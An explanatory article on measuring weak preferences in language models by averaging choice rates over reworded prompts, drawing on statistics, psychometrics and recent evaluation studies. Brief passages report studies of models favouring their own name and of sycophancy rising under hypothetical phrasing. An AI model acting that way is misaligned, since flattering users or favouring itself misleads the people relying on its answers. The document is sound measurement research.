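# Averaging over reworded prompts to detect weak preferences in language models

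## What a choice rate is and why one prompt cannot establish it

Averaging over reworded prompts measures what a language model tends to choose when no answer is correct. An option's choice rate is the share of trials in which the model picks it. A researcher presents the same choice in many forms, measures each option's choice rate in each form, and averages the results. Researchers average because a model that picks one option in one prompt will often pick the other after a small change to the phrasing, the order of the options or the layout.

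Choice rates matter even when they are close to one half. Bias auditors look for small tilts because models make so many decisions. A system that favours one of two equally good candidates 55 per cent of the time does little harm in a single case, but over a million cases it chooses the favoured side 100,000 more times than the other. People who study models' values have a different reason. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that nobody can trust an autonomous agent whose choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in the next. Work on model welfare, which asks whether AI systems have interests that deserve moral weight, treats a model's choices between tasks as one kind of evidence, and those tendencies may also be slight.

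### How a model answers a forced choice

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) gives an example prompt that describes two investment portfolios. Option A offers an expected return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and Option B offers 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent, so B pays more on average but its returns vary more. The prompt asks for the preferred portfolio and allows only "A" or "B" as a reply. This is a forced choice, a question that requires one of two options and offers no neutral answer.

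A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a fixed rule turns the scores into probabilities. Leaving aside all tokens except the two labels, the probability of A is

P(A) = exp(a/T) / [exp(a/T) + exp(b/T)]

where a and b are the logits of the two labels and T is a setting called temperature. The software then draws one token at random with these probabilities. Only the gap between a and b matters. If A leads by 0.4, the model picks A about 60 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1, about 69 per cent at 0.5 and about 55 per cent at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the rate approaches 100 per cent.

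A choice rate therefore applies only to the temperature at which it was measured. Temperature zero is a bad setting for detecting small tendencies, because the model picks A every time whether A's lead is 0.04 or 4. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) makes the same point about evaluation in general, that temperature zero hides a model's uncertainty without removing it.

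With an open-weight model, a researcher can read the two logits directly. Most commercial models do not allow this, so the researcher sends the same prompt many times and counts the answers. For some models, repeated sampling is the only option. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has no mode without reasoning, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the settings for temperature and token probabilities whenever the model reasons before it answers.

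Counting introduces sampling noise, the variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. If the true rate is 60 per cent, a count based on 50 draws has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and one based on 200 draws about 3.5. *You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* (2026) uses a typical scale, with 50 questions about favourite animals and 200 responses to each at a temperature of 1.0. It calculates a preference rate for each question and then averages the 50 rates.

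### Why weak preferences are the hard case

A weak preference is a tendency to pick one option somewhat more often than the other, for example 55 to 65 per cent of the time. (In economics, the phrase instead means that one option is at least as good as another.) Indifference means having no tendency towards either option.

At a temperature of 1, a choice rate between 55 and 65 per cent corresponds to a lead of 0.2 to 0.6 in the logits, and a rate of 95 per cent corresponds to a lead of about 3. If a change of wording reduces the lead by 0.5 in both cases, a strong preference drops from 95 to 92 per cent, a barely noticeable change, but a weak preference drops from 60 to about 48 per cent, so the model now chooses the other option more often.

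Buchanan and Foster found much the same in their portfolio experiments. Moving an option to another place in the menu, or adding a third portfolio that was clearly worse, changed how strongly the models favoured one option over another. But the order of preference stayed fairly stable, and the instability appeared only when the models were nearly indifferent between the options.

### Three sources of variation

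In this example, a researcher asks the portfolio question in four wordings. All the figures below are invented. The long-run rate is the rate that an unlimited number of draws would give, which nobody can observe in practice.

| Wording | Long-run rate for A | Prompt effect (points) | Rate in 50 draws | Rate in 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Choose the portfolio you prefer." | 72% | +12 | 78% | 71.6% |
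| "Which portfolio would you pick?" | 55% | −5 | 48% | 55.5% |
| "Select one of these two portfolios." | 64% | +4 | 68% | 63.8% |
| "Which of these suits you better?" | 49% | −11 | 54% | 49.5% |
| Average | 60% | 0 | 62% | 60.1% |

The tendency of interest is the 60 per cent at the foot of the second column, which is a weak preference for the safer portfolio. It is an average over these four wordings, and a different set might give a somewhat different figure. The prompt effect is the shift in choice rate that one form of the prompt causes, such as the 12 points that the first wording adds. The remaining difference is sampling noise, such as the gap between the first wording's rate of 72 per cent and the 78 per cent observed in 50 draws.

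Drawing more answers from one prompt reduces only the sampling noise. If a researcher picks one of the four wordings at random and draws n answers, the expected squared error is the variance of the prompt effects plus a noise term of roughly p(1−p)/n, where p is the choice rate. In the table, the prompt effects have a standard deviation of 8.7 points, so the typical error is about 11 points with 50 draws and still just under 9 with 5,000.

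The extra draws can even mislead, because they make a wrong figure look precise. A researcher who drew 5,000 answers using only the first wording would report 71.6 per cent, give or take 1.2 points, an interval well above 60. A colleague who drew as many with the fourth wording would report that the model has no preference. Messing's simulations show the same problem in evaluation. As the number of test items grew, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true value less and less often, because the variance from the choice of prompt and grading model did not shrink.

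The opposite approach, many wordings with one draw each, does not separate the effect of the prompt from the noise. *Brittlebench* (2026), a test of how much prompt changes affect models, ran each altered item once, so it treats its estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper bound. The noise is not always negligible. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026), between 10 and 34 per cent of the variance in output arose within a single model.

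### What counts as the same question

A prompt transformation is a change to a prompt's wording, order, labels or layout that is meant to keep its meaning. A rewrite can still change the meaning by mistake. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) describes a survey question whose stem was incomplete without its answer options. GPT-5.6-Sol misread the stem when it was given no options, and wrote five new versions that nobody could answer with the original ones. It wrote five sound versions once the options were included.

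A shift caused by a new deployment context, the setting in which the model operates, is not a prompt effect in the sense used here, even if the question stays the same. The new context may give the model good reason to choose differently. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), a study of how models choose between countries, compared a change of context with an alternative wording. The change of context produced a significant shift in 37 per cent of the comparisons, and the alternative wording did so in 10 per cent.

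The size of prompt effects on questions of value and opinion varies a great deal. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a reworded English version of the Political Compass questionnaire moved four models by between 0.9 and 2.5 points on its economic axis, which runs from −10 to +10. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) put ten questions from international values surveys to twelve models. They measured the spread of answers over ten repeats of one prompt, then over 30 versions of the instructions that preceded the question. The sum of the two spreads was larger than the differences between models in 49 of 117 usable pairs of model and question. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered differently than it had under the reference prompt in 25 of the 29 other versions.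 Some of those versions were deliberately friendly or combative in tone, which may have changed the meaning, so the result probably overstates the effect of plain rewording.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), by contrast, found that rewording produced no statistically reliable shift in the choice rate across 262 matched prompts and four models. It asked models what they would attend to first, in one case a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain. Each rewrite had to pass two judges, who checked that it kept the meaning and constraints of the task, read as natural English and changed the wording. This careful screening may partly explain the result. But the average can also stay the same while the choice rates for individual prompts shift in opposite directions, so a researcher with only one of those prompts could still be misled by its wording.

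### Where the multi-prompt idea comes from

The case for using many prompts developed in research on testing models' abilities. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions for models, used to come with a single instruction template for each task, and testers inserted each question into it. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) studied how much the choice of template mattered. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo rewrite the instructions, checked the rewrites by hand, and kept an average of 240 per task for one benchmark and 175 for another. The evaluation covered about 6.5 million instances, 20 models and 39 tasks.

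Trivial edits to instructions caused large changes in models' scores. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" in instructions such as "Write a word that excludes the letter" lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by an average of 28 points and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46. Replacing a full stop with a colon at the end of one instruction raised another model's score from 4 to 65 per cent. Because the same edit helped some models and hurt others, rankings also changed. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Wording made a statistically significant difference to performance in 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases.

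Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that testers should report performance over a set of paraphrases, and that the right summary depends on its purpose. A developer who will build one fixed template into a product wants the score under the best wording, while someone judging a model's robustness wants the average over all the wordings. These two scores can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, two models tied for first place with 74 per cent under their best instructions but averaged 17 and 15 per cent over the full set.

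Most of the models in that study were small, and all are now old. With recent models, Messing found that accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 per cent across four prompt variants. This is reassuring about total scores, but *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) summarizes the later literature as showing that paraphrases change individual answers even when overall accuracy and rough rankings stay stable. A researcher testing whether a model prefers one portfolio to another is asking a single question, so there is no total in which these changes could cancel out.

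### No answer key

A benchmark also has right answers, so when accuracy is 4 per cent under one wording and 65 per cent under another, the tester knows which wording failed. A preference question has no right answer to check against. As Buchanan and Foster write, when two ends conflict, "no choice is correct in the abstract". The tester therefore cannot tell from the rates alone whether 72 per cent for the safer portfolio is a better measurement than 49 per cent.

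Researchers can identify some faulty wordings without looking at which option they favour. Buchanan and Foster measure the probability that the model's reply is one of the permitted labels, and a researcher can drop a prompt that scores badly on this. Among the wordings that pass, none is "best" in the way that one can be on a benchmark, because a question about preferences has no correct answer. Choosing the highest-scoring wording would mean choosing the one most favourable to the option the researcher hoped would win. Researchers can still average over the wordings, since an average doesn't require an answer key.

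Keeping an established survey question's original wording seems right for comparing models with the people who answered it, but that is no reason to think this wording captures a model's own tendency better than another would. Nguyen and Ahmad argue that researchers should keep the original wording. They had reworded an item on the importance of God to get around one model's refusals, and when they restored the survey's wording, the item went from the least reliable of the ten to sixth.

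## Why a real but weak preference fails a test of perfect consistency

Without an answer key, a researcher might credit a model with a preference only if it gives the same underlying answer under every transformation of a prompt. A model with a real but weak preference will almost always fail this test of perfect consistency, and adding more prompts makes failure even more likely.

Suppose that a model picks option X with probability p on each of k prompts, and that no answer influences another. The chance that it picks X every time is p^k, and the chance that it picks the other option every time is (1−p)^k. So

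P(all k answers agree) = p^k + (1−p)^k

| Choice rate for X | 2 prompts | 5 prompts | 10 prompts | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 6% | 0.2% | under 0.01% |
| 60% | 52% | 9% | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 90% | 82% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

With ten prompts, a model needs a choice rate of about 93 per cent to have an even chance of passing. A model with a rate of 60 per cent fails 99.4 per cent of the time and an indifferent model fails 99.8 per cent of the time, so a researcher can learn almost nothing from a failure about whether the model has a weak preference or none.

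Averaging easily separates a weak preference from indifference. In 1,000 independent choices, a model that prefers X 60 per cent of the time picks it about 600 times. An indifferent model would pick it about 500 times, with a standard error of about 16, so 600 is more than six standard errors from chance. Repeated answers to the same few prompts are not independent, and the significance tests described later have to allow for this. Adding prompts makes the average more precise, but it also shrinks the chance of unanimous answers towards zero.

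The formula assumes that every prompt has the same choice rate. If the rates differ and the noise is independent, unanimous answers are even rarer. The four portfolio wordings in the earlier example had choice rates of 72, 55, 64 and 49 per cent. Asking each once would give four matching answers 14.7 per cent of the time, compared with 15.5 per cent if every rate were 60 per cent.

### A model of margin, prompt effect and noise

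A simple statistical model shows where a choice rate of 60 per cent can come from. It assumes an underlying scale that nobody observes directly. The preference margin m is the model's average lean towards X on this scale. Each prompt adds a prompt effect, measured here on the underlying scale instead of in percentage points, which follows a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t². Each answer adds noise with mean zero and variance s². The model picks X whenever

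m + prompt effect + noise > 0

The sum of the three terms has mean m and variance s² + t², so the averaged choice rate, the rate over all the prompts, is

Φ(m / √(s² + t²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A margin of about a quarter of the total standard deviation gives a rate of 60 per cent. On a single prompt with effect u, the rate is Φ((m + u)/s).

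Very different models can have the same averaged choice rate. The three cases below have the same m and s² + t² and differ only in the source of the variation.

| Source of variation | Choice rates on single prompts | Two answers to one prompt agree | Answers to two different prompts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 60% on every prompt | 52% | 52% |
| Half noise, half prompt effects | Spread around the average | 68% | 52% |
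| Prompt effects only | 100% on six prompts in ten, 0% on the rest | 100% | 52% |

In the last case, the model would give the same answer to a prompt even if it were asked a thousand times. Its preference across prompts is still weak, because four in ten prompts always produce the opposite answer.

A more varied set of prompts also lowers the averaged choice rate, so a preference with the same margin looks weaker. If m is half of s, the rate is 69 per cent when the prompts have no effect, 64 per cent when t equals s, and 59 per cent when t is twice s.

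The idea is almost a century old. Louis Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), began from the fact that an observer who compares the same two things on different occasions gives different verdicts. With two handwriting specimens, for example, the observer's impression of each one's excellence fluctuates. Thurstone called the standard deviation of these impressions the discriminal dispersion. The observer may not answer "equal", so this is a forced choice. Thurstone's law is

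S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where S₁ and S₂ are the specimens' positions on the scale, σ₁ and σ₂ are their dispersions, r is the correlation between the fluctuations, and x₁₂ is the normal deviate for the share of judgements that favour the first specimen. For a share of 60 per cent, x₁₂ is 0.25. The left side corresponds to m and the square root to √(s² + t²), although Thurstone did not separate the effect of the question from other fluctuation. Nor did Thurstone claim to have found a scale inside the observer. The scale was "at best an artificial construct", defined so that the fluctuations would be normal.

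In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied Thurstone's model to 23 language models. They asked each model to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot. They showed each pair in both orders, pooled the answers, and fitted a mean and a variance to every outcome. In this approach, a 60 to 40 split is ordinary evidence that two outcomes lie close together on the scale.

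### Standards that allow choices to vary

People often choose x on some occasions and y on others even when their tastes have not changed. To allow for this, Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, proposed that a person prefers x to y if they choose x more than half the time. Under this definition, choosing x 60 per cent of the time counts as a preference, just as choosing it every time does.

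A majority in a single pair is easy to find, so the real check comes from a third option. Preferences are transitive if anyone who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Tversky's probabilistic version is weak stochastic transitivity:

if P(x over y) ≥ ½ and P(y over z) ≥ ½, then P(x over z) ≥ ½

A model that picks A over B 60 per cent of the time, B over C 58 per cent and A over C 55 per cent meets this standard but would fail almost any test of perfect consistency.

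Choices can still break the rule. Tversky designed five gambles, ranging from a 7 in 24 chance of $5.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $4.00, and screened 18 students to find those likely to make circular choices. Eight then made 20 choices between each pair. One student chose each gamble over the next in the series 75 to 85 per cent of the time, but chose the first over the last only 15 per cent of the time. This student mostly chose the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles, but the better odds when comparing the two extremes. Tversky reported significant violations for five of the eight students.

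Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), dispute what such violations prove. They describe a student who offers an advisor a choice of two meeting places, three times a week. The advisor picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. This circle violates weak stochastic transitivity. But the advisor always picks the place nearest to that day's classroom, and teaches in a different building on each of the three days. The three places therefore have a clear order on any given day, and the circle appears only when the student combines the choices from different days.

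Regenwetter and colleagues therefore prefer a mixture model, in which a person is in one of several states at any moment and each state has its own transitive ranking. The model implies a different condition, the triangle inequality:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1

The advisor's figures give ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, the highest value a mixture of rankings can produce. A second advisor in the same story has rates of 90, 90 and 70 per cent. These meet Tversky's standard but give 1.1, so no mixture of rankings could produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalysed the data from Tversky's eight participants and found one significant violation of the mixture model. In their own replication, 18 people each made choices from three sets of gambles, and the only two significant violations came from the same person. Birnbaum (2011) points out in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*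 that the test relies on the assumption that every choice is a fresh random draw from the mixture.

They also warn that when choice rates are close to one half, as they are for weak preferences, small samples often produce circles by chance, and a test of weak stochastic transitivity may then report violations far too often.

The same answers from a language model can meet a tolerant standard of consistency and fail a strict one. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, using 12 sets of choices per model. The tolerant standard required at least half of the choice probability in every pair to follow a single ranking, and 36 of the 60 sets met it. The strict standard required nine-tenths, and only 8 sets met it. DeepSeek often had an order of priorities but never a firm one, meeting the tolerant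 standard in 9 of its 12 sets and the strict standard in none.

Averaging can also create an ordering that no single set of answers has, just as adding up the advisor's days created a circle that no single day had. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choice probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a tidy ranking of moral principles. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, this ranking matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. Some of this mismatch may come from their materials, because the sets contained different stories of differing severity, and averaging over different questions is riskier than averaging over rewordings of one question. But they also showed each pair in two orders, and changing only the order, which leaves the question the same, often changed the ranking.

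Another result shows the limits of the single-margin model. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open-weight models on comparisons of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and atomic half-lives. If each option has one score and the same kind of noise, a model that favours X over Y and Y over Z should favour X over Z at least as strongly as in either of those pairs. The language models broke this condition more than such noise could explain, even within a single wording and order. In a dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred the old woman over the athlete.

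A mixture of several rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. On the moral dilemmas, it took only one ranking to predict Gemma 4 31B's choices, but nearly five for DeepSeek-R1 14B's. Mazeika and colleagues' version of Thurstone's model gives each option its own variance, so it can break the strict condition without a second ranking. It still cannot produce a true circle like the one with the athlete. They found that circles made up less than 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest models they tested, which suggests that one scale is often a good approximation. Whether or not one scale fits, the averaged choice rate has a clear meaning for a single pair of options, but it is less safe to read it as the distance between two fixed scores.

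### Consistent answers without a preference

A model can also be perfectly consistent without preferring what an option contains. Suppose a researcher names two portfolios "Secure" and "Growth", rewrites the instructions in a hundred ways, and finds that the model picks "Secure" every time. The researcher then swaps the figures, so that "Secure" now has the higher return and the higher risk, and the model still picks "Secure". It passed the consistency test because it favors the word "Secure", so the researcher cannot infer from its choices how it weighs risk against return. Rewriting the instructions could not have detected this, because every version kept the same two names.

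*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o favoured the name GPT at rates between 85 and 99 per cent under three variations of the task. Either an attraction to the word "GPT" or a tendency to favour whatever the model takes itself to be could explain this consistent preference. When the prompt gave the model a false identity, the rate fell to almost zero, which rules out a simple attraction to the word.

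A similar problem arises when researchers use consistency to measure competence. In a preliminary experiment, which a colleague posted on the forum LessWrong, Caspar Oesterheld tested whether consistency could indicate skill in philosophy, where correct answers are hard to establish. Models rated critiques of arguments, and Oesterheld compared their ratings of 398 reworded critiques with those of the originals. Across 32 models, inconsistency correlated with error on the rating task at 0.38, or 0.19 with one extreme model included. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. When Oesterheld varied the instructions given to a single model, the correlation was 0.24 for GPT-5 Nano and 0.03 for Haiku 3. Competent models may be somewhat more consistent, but these correlations are too weak to use consistency as a measure of competence.

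A model can also score well for consistency by giving every critique about the same rating. Oesterheld adjusted for this by dividing the difference in ratings between rewordings by the variance of the model's ratings over the whole dataset. A consistency score for preferences needs a similar check that the answers change when the options do.

Oesterheld's definition of consistency is much less strict than unanimity, requiring only that two versions of a question receive similar answers on average over many samples. A model that picks X 60 per cent of the time under both wordings is perfectly consistent in this sense, although a pair of single answers, one from each wording, would disagree 48 per cent of the time. The measured averages can differ by chance even when the true rates are equal. With 20 answers to each wording and a true rate of 60 per cent, the typical gap is about 15 percentage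 points, so Oesterheld subtracts the part of the squared gap expected from sampling noise.

### What unanimous answers are good for

Unanimous answers are evidence of a strong preference. Ten matching answers are more than 50 times as likely from a model with a choice rate of 90 per cent as from one with 60 per cent. A pass is therefore more informative than a failure, provided the prompts vary enough to give the model a chance to change its answer.

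Strength matters most when somebody will act on a single answer. If two people ask a model in their own words which portfolio to buy, and its averaged choice rate is 60 per cent, they get opposite advice 48 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent, this falls to 2 per cent. Chawla and colleagues make the same point about evaluation, noting that a user receives one sampled response, so an average can look stable while individual conversations differ. Someone deciding whether an agent may sell a client's shares without asking needs to know that its choice is predictable. But an auditor looking for a small bias over a million decisions needs the average, because a test that requires unanimity would miss the bias.

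### Whether variable answers amount to a preference

Some researchers would not call a 60 per cent tendency a preference if the wording determines each answer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), a study of choices between sooner and later rewards, says that a model whose choice flips when the labels or the order change "is not expressing a preference, it is responding to surface form".

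The objection has force because a lopsided set of prompts can make reactions to wording look like a preference. Suppose a model selects the safer portfolio whenever the question contains the word "choose" and the riskier one whenever it contains "pick". If 60 of a researcher's 100 prompts contain "choose" and the rest contain "pick", the model will select the safer portfolio 60 per cent of the time, regardless of risk. The statistical model above would still assign it a positive margin, because m is defined as the average lean over the prompts in the set. A larger set with the same imbalance would only make the result more significant.

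Survey researchers have argued over the same question about people since the 1960s. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) describes interviews in which only 45 to 55 per cent of people gave the same answer to a political question six months later. About 30 per cent would have done so by chance. The political scientist Philip Converse had argued in 1964 that many such people have no real attitude and choose almost at random. Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, replied that vague questions, not the respondents, caused nearly all of the inconsistency.

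Zaller and Feldman reject both accounts. They argue that most people hold conflicting considerations and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind, which depends partly on chance and partly on the questionnaire. One teacher firmly favoured more government spending in May, citing a crisis in education, and a month later favoured cuts because government was too big. When interviewers asked people to stop and think before answering, about three-quarters showed some sign of conflict. If language models work at all like this, a reworded prompt may change which considerations count, and the averaged choice rate would measure a real property of the model, the balance of those considerations over the set of prompts, rather than a settled opinion.

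Recent evidence also shows that people's answers vary even when they know which option is better. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, found that 23 per cent of people, on average across 53 surveys, changed their answer to an identical question with two options. A person who picks one option with probability p changes their answer with probability 2p(1−p), which is 48 per cent at p = 0.6 and only 50 per cent for a coin flip. In one experiment, they told respondents that Candidate A had a three in four chance of being better for them and the country, then asked them to vote for four offices. About 45 per cent did not choose A all four times. Jenke and King attribute such variation to randomness inherent in human beings, a biological explanation that does not carry over to software. But their experiment undermines the general inference that someone whose answers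 vary has no preference.

A language model can also lean towards an option and react to wording at the same time. In the statistical model, the lean (m) and the reaction to wording (t) are separate quantities, and both can be large. Several kinds of evidence can help settle whether the lean would exist without the particular words in the prompts.

One check is to have somebody who has not seen the first results write a new set of prompts. A model that leans towards safety should have a similar average choice rate in both sets. The rate for the model that reacts to "choose" and "pick" would depend on the share of prompts containing each word, and would perhaps be 60 per cent in one set and 30 per cent in the other.

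Researchers can also keep the words and change what they refer to. If the model's choice follows the figures when they move from "Secure" to "Growth", the figures affect the choice. Offering an identical portfolio under both names gives a baseline. Under Buchanan and Foster's axioms, two labels for the same alternative should have the same probability, so any tilt toward one label must come from the names, their order or some other feature of the prompt.

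A preference should also show up in related choices. As the safer portfolio is made gradually worse, the model should choose it less often across most wordings, which experiments with graded options test. And if the model leans towards portfolio A over B and B over C, it should lean towards A over C in prompts that weren't used for the first two measurements. If the tendency came from the wording of one question, there would be no reason to expect either result.

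## Choosing the prompts and averaging the choices

A researcher produces an averaged choice rate by deciding which features of the question may vary, generating variants, discarding any that change the meaning, weighting the rest and averaging their choice rates. A poor decision at any step can make a weak preference appear where there is none or hide a real one.

### What to vary

Transformations range from a stray comma to a new language. This table applies the main kinds to the portfolio question.

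| Kind of change | Example | How it could change the question |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation and layout | "Option A:" becomes "Option A -" | It rarely does, unless the text becomes hard to read |
| Paraphrase | "Choose the portfolio you prefer" becomes "Select the portfolio you favour" | A looser substitute such as "recommend" asks for advice |
| Question frame | "Which would you choose?" becomes "Which would you turn down?" | Rejecting may direct attention to an option's faults |
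| Tone | "Please tell me which you prefer" becomes "Just pick one" | Flattery or hostility may hint at the answer the user wants |
| Language | English becomes Korean | The words for "risk" may have different associations |

Within each variant, researchers usually also swap the order and labels of the options.

Even changes to punctuation can be too extreme to include. *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy* (2026) adds increasing numbers of stray marks to a question about the richest person who didn't finish high school. The mildest version has one misplaced comma, and the most extreme has brackets and exclamation marks around almost every word. A graded series like this can show how much corruption a model tolerates, but no user would type the last version, so it doesn't belong in an average meant to describe ordinary questions.

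Asking the opposite question can expose a bias that paraphrasing would miss. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) compares answers to "Which city is larger?" with answers to "Which city is smaller?" For portfolios, a researcher can ask which of the two the model would choose and which it would reject, then count rejecting one as choosing the other. A model that names whichever portfolio is more striking would name the same one both times, and the two answers would cancel out.

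Some variants that look alike measure different things. *Value Leakage* (2026) uses four wordings to measure how much a model likes an activity on a scale from 0 to 100. In one, a user who is considering the activity asks how much the model would like them to do it. Another is about how much the model would personally enjoy it. A model could give a high rating to a user seeing a dentist and a low rating to going itself, so an average over these wordings mixes two quantities.

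Messing's stricter rule is that all variants must measure the same thing, so the task, inserted content, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring method must stay constant. Under this rule, a version that asks for a rating or lets the model reason first, when the others don't, is a separate experiment, as is a version with a new deployment context.

### Generating variants and checking their meaning

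The quickest way to get variants is to ask a language model to reword the question, but the results may cover only a narrow range. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) used automatic rules to sort the rewordings produced by such open-ended requests. Most were formal rewrites or swapped synonyms, and very few changed a preposition. The rules made enough mistakes that these proportions are rough.

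With their own framework, AUGMENT, they request one kind of change at a time: new prepositions, synonyms, a switch between active and passive voice, formal style, or African American English. Each instruction also lists what must stay the same, so a model told to change the prepositions is also told not to use new synonyms. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote up to five versions of every sentence, in order of preference.

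A version has to pass three checks:

- **Instruction adherence:** it makes the requested change and no other. Grammar-tagging software and text classifiers test this.
- **Semantic similarity:** it keeps the meaning. A model converts both sentences into vectors, and the similarity score between them must reach 0.75.
- **Realism:** it sounds like something a person would write. Another model measures how unexpected the words are, and the rewrite may be at most 2.5 times as unexpected as the original.

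To find out how well the automatic filter worked, Chataigner and colleagues compared it with human judgements of 4,452 rewrites.

| Kind of change | Accepted rewrites that people judged valid | Valid rewrites that the filter accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Formal style | 93% | 90% |
| Prepositions | 89% | 91% |
| African American English | 83% | 76% |
| Synonyms | 67% | 91% |
| Active or passive voice | 43% | 72% |

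More than half of the voice changes that passed were invalid. Most of the errors were failures to follow the instruction, such as adding a synonym, which don't necessarily change a prompt's meaning. The errors therefore matter less to someone who only wants a set of equivalent prompts than to a researcher studying how the passive voice affects a model's answers.

Human judgement is also an unreliable standard. Two annotators agreed on synonym rewrites only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.23 for GPT-4o's rewrites and 0.16 for DeepSeek's (0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement). Most of their disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural. The realism check also rejected many valid rewrites in African American English, perhaps because the model it used assigned the dialect a low probability. A filter like this can remove the prompts that represent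 a particular group of users.

When no rewrite passed, AUGMENT kept the original sentence. This is a sensible default for an audit, but it gives the original wording extra weight and makes a model look more consistent than it is.

Similarity scores are an especially weak safeguard for preference questions. "Which portfolio do you prefer?" and "Which portfolio do you recommend?" share most of their words and would probably pass, yet a model could sensibly answer them differently. One further check is to try each variant on a choice with an obvious answer, such as two portfolios of equal risk, one with a higher return. If a model that normally gets this right picks the worse portfolio under one variant, that variant is probably confusing. This tests the wording without looking at the preference under study, but it would not catch the switch from "prefer" to "recommend".

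### Whether the kind of change matters

Measuring each kind of rewrite separately can reveal effects that the average hides. Chataigner and colleagues tested nine small open-weight models on BBQ, a benchmark of social stereotypes. Over all five kinds of rewrite, the accuracy of Llama-3-8B fell by a relative 0.12 per cent, but it rose by 1.9 per cent with formal rewrites and fell by 1.6 per cent with synonym substitutions. Effects on single subjects were larger. Gemma 3 12B lost nearly 12 per cent of its accuracy in abstract algebra when the voice changed, though some of that loss may come from the faulty rewrites that the filter let through.

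In 2026, participants in an AI-safety training programme posted a five-day study on LessWrong of how different kinds of prompt changes affect alignment tests. They measured honesty, willingness to persuade, and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. GPT-4o-mini wrote 26 variations of each base prompt, from formatting changes and typos to shifts in sentiment, and 14 models answered them. The participants expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to answer more consistently, but they found no clear trend in either case.

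The study was too small to rule these trends out. Each test had two or three base prompts, and each model answered each variation four times. If a model gives a certain answer half the time, a rate based on four answers has a standard error of 25 percentage points. The participants also listed the quality of the machine-written variations among the sources of error they would examine next.

In the sycophancy test, nearly all the models' scores varied more between rewordings than between repeats of one prompt, so wording had some effect. Phrasing a request as hypothetical consistently made the models more sycophantic. But a hypothetical question is arguably a different question, so this result may reflect a change in meaning more than sensitivity to wording.

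### From answers to an average

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) formalized the procedure in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They presented 28 models with 1,367 moral scenarios. In one, a terminally ill mother asks for help ending her life, and the model must choose between assisting and refusing.

A model produces text, and many different texts can express the same choice. "A", "Option A" and "I would pick the safer one" may all count as action a. Scherrer and colleagues call the set of such texts c(a) and define the action likelihood as their combined probability:

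p(a | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over every text s in c(a)

For a question x, an option's choice rate on a single prompt was estimated by sampling, since nobody can list every possible text. Answers were sampled at a temperature of 1, matched to actions by rule, and counted.

The marginal action likelihood extends this to a set Z of question forms:

p(a | Z(x)) = Σ p(z) p(a | z(x)), summed over every form z in Z

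The averaged choice rate weights each form z by p(z), and the weights add up to 1. Scherrer and colleagues used three templates, each with the options in both orders, and gave all six forms equal weight. The templates, named *A/B*, *Repeat* and *Compare*, call for different kinds of answer, so under Messing's rule they would count as separate designs. Some small OpenAI models did answer them inconsistently.

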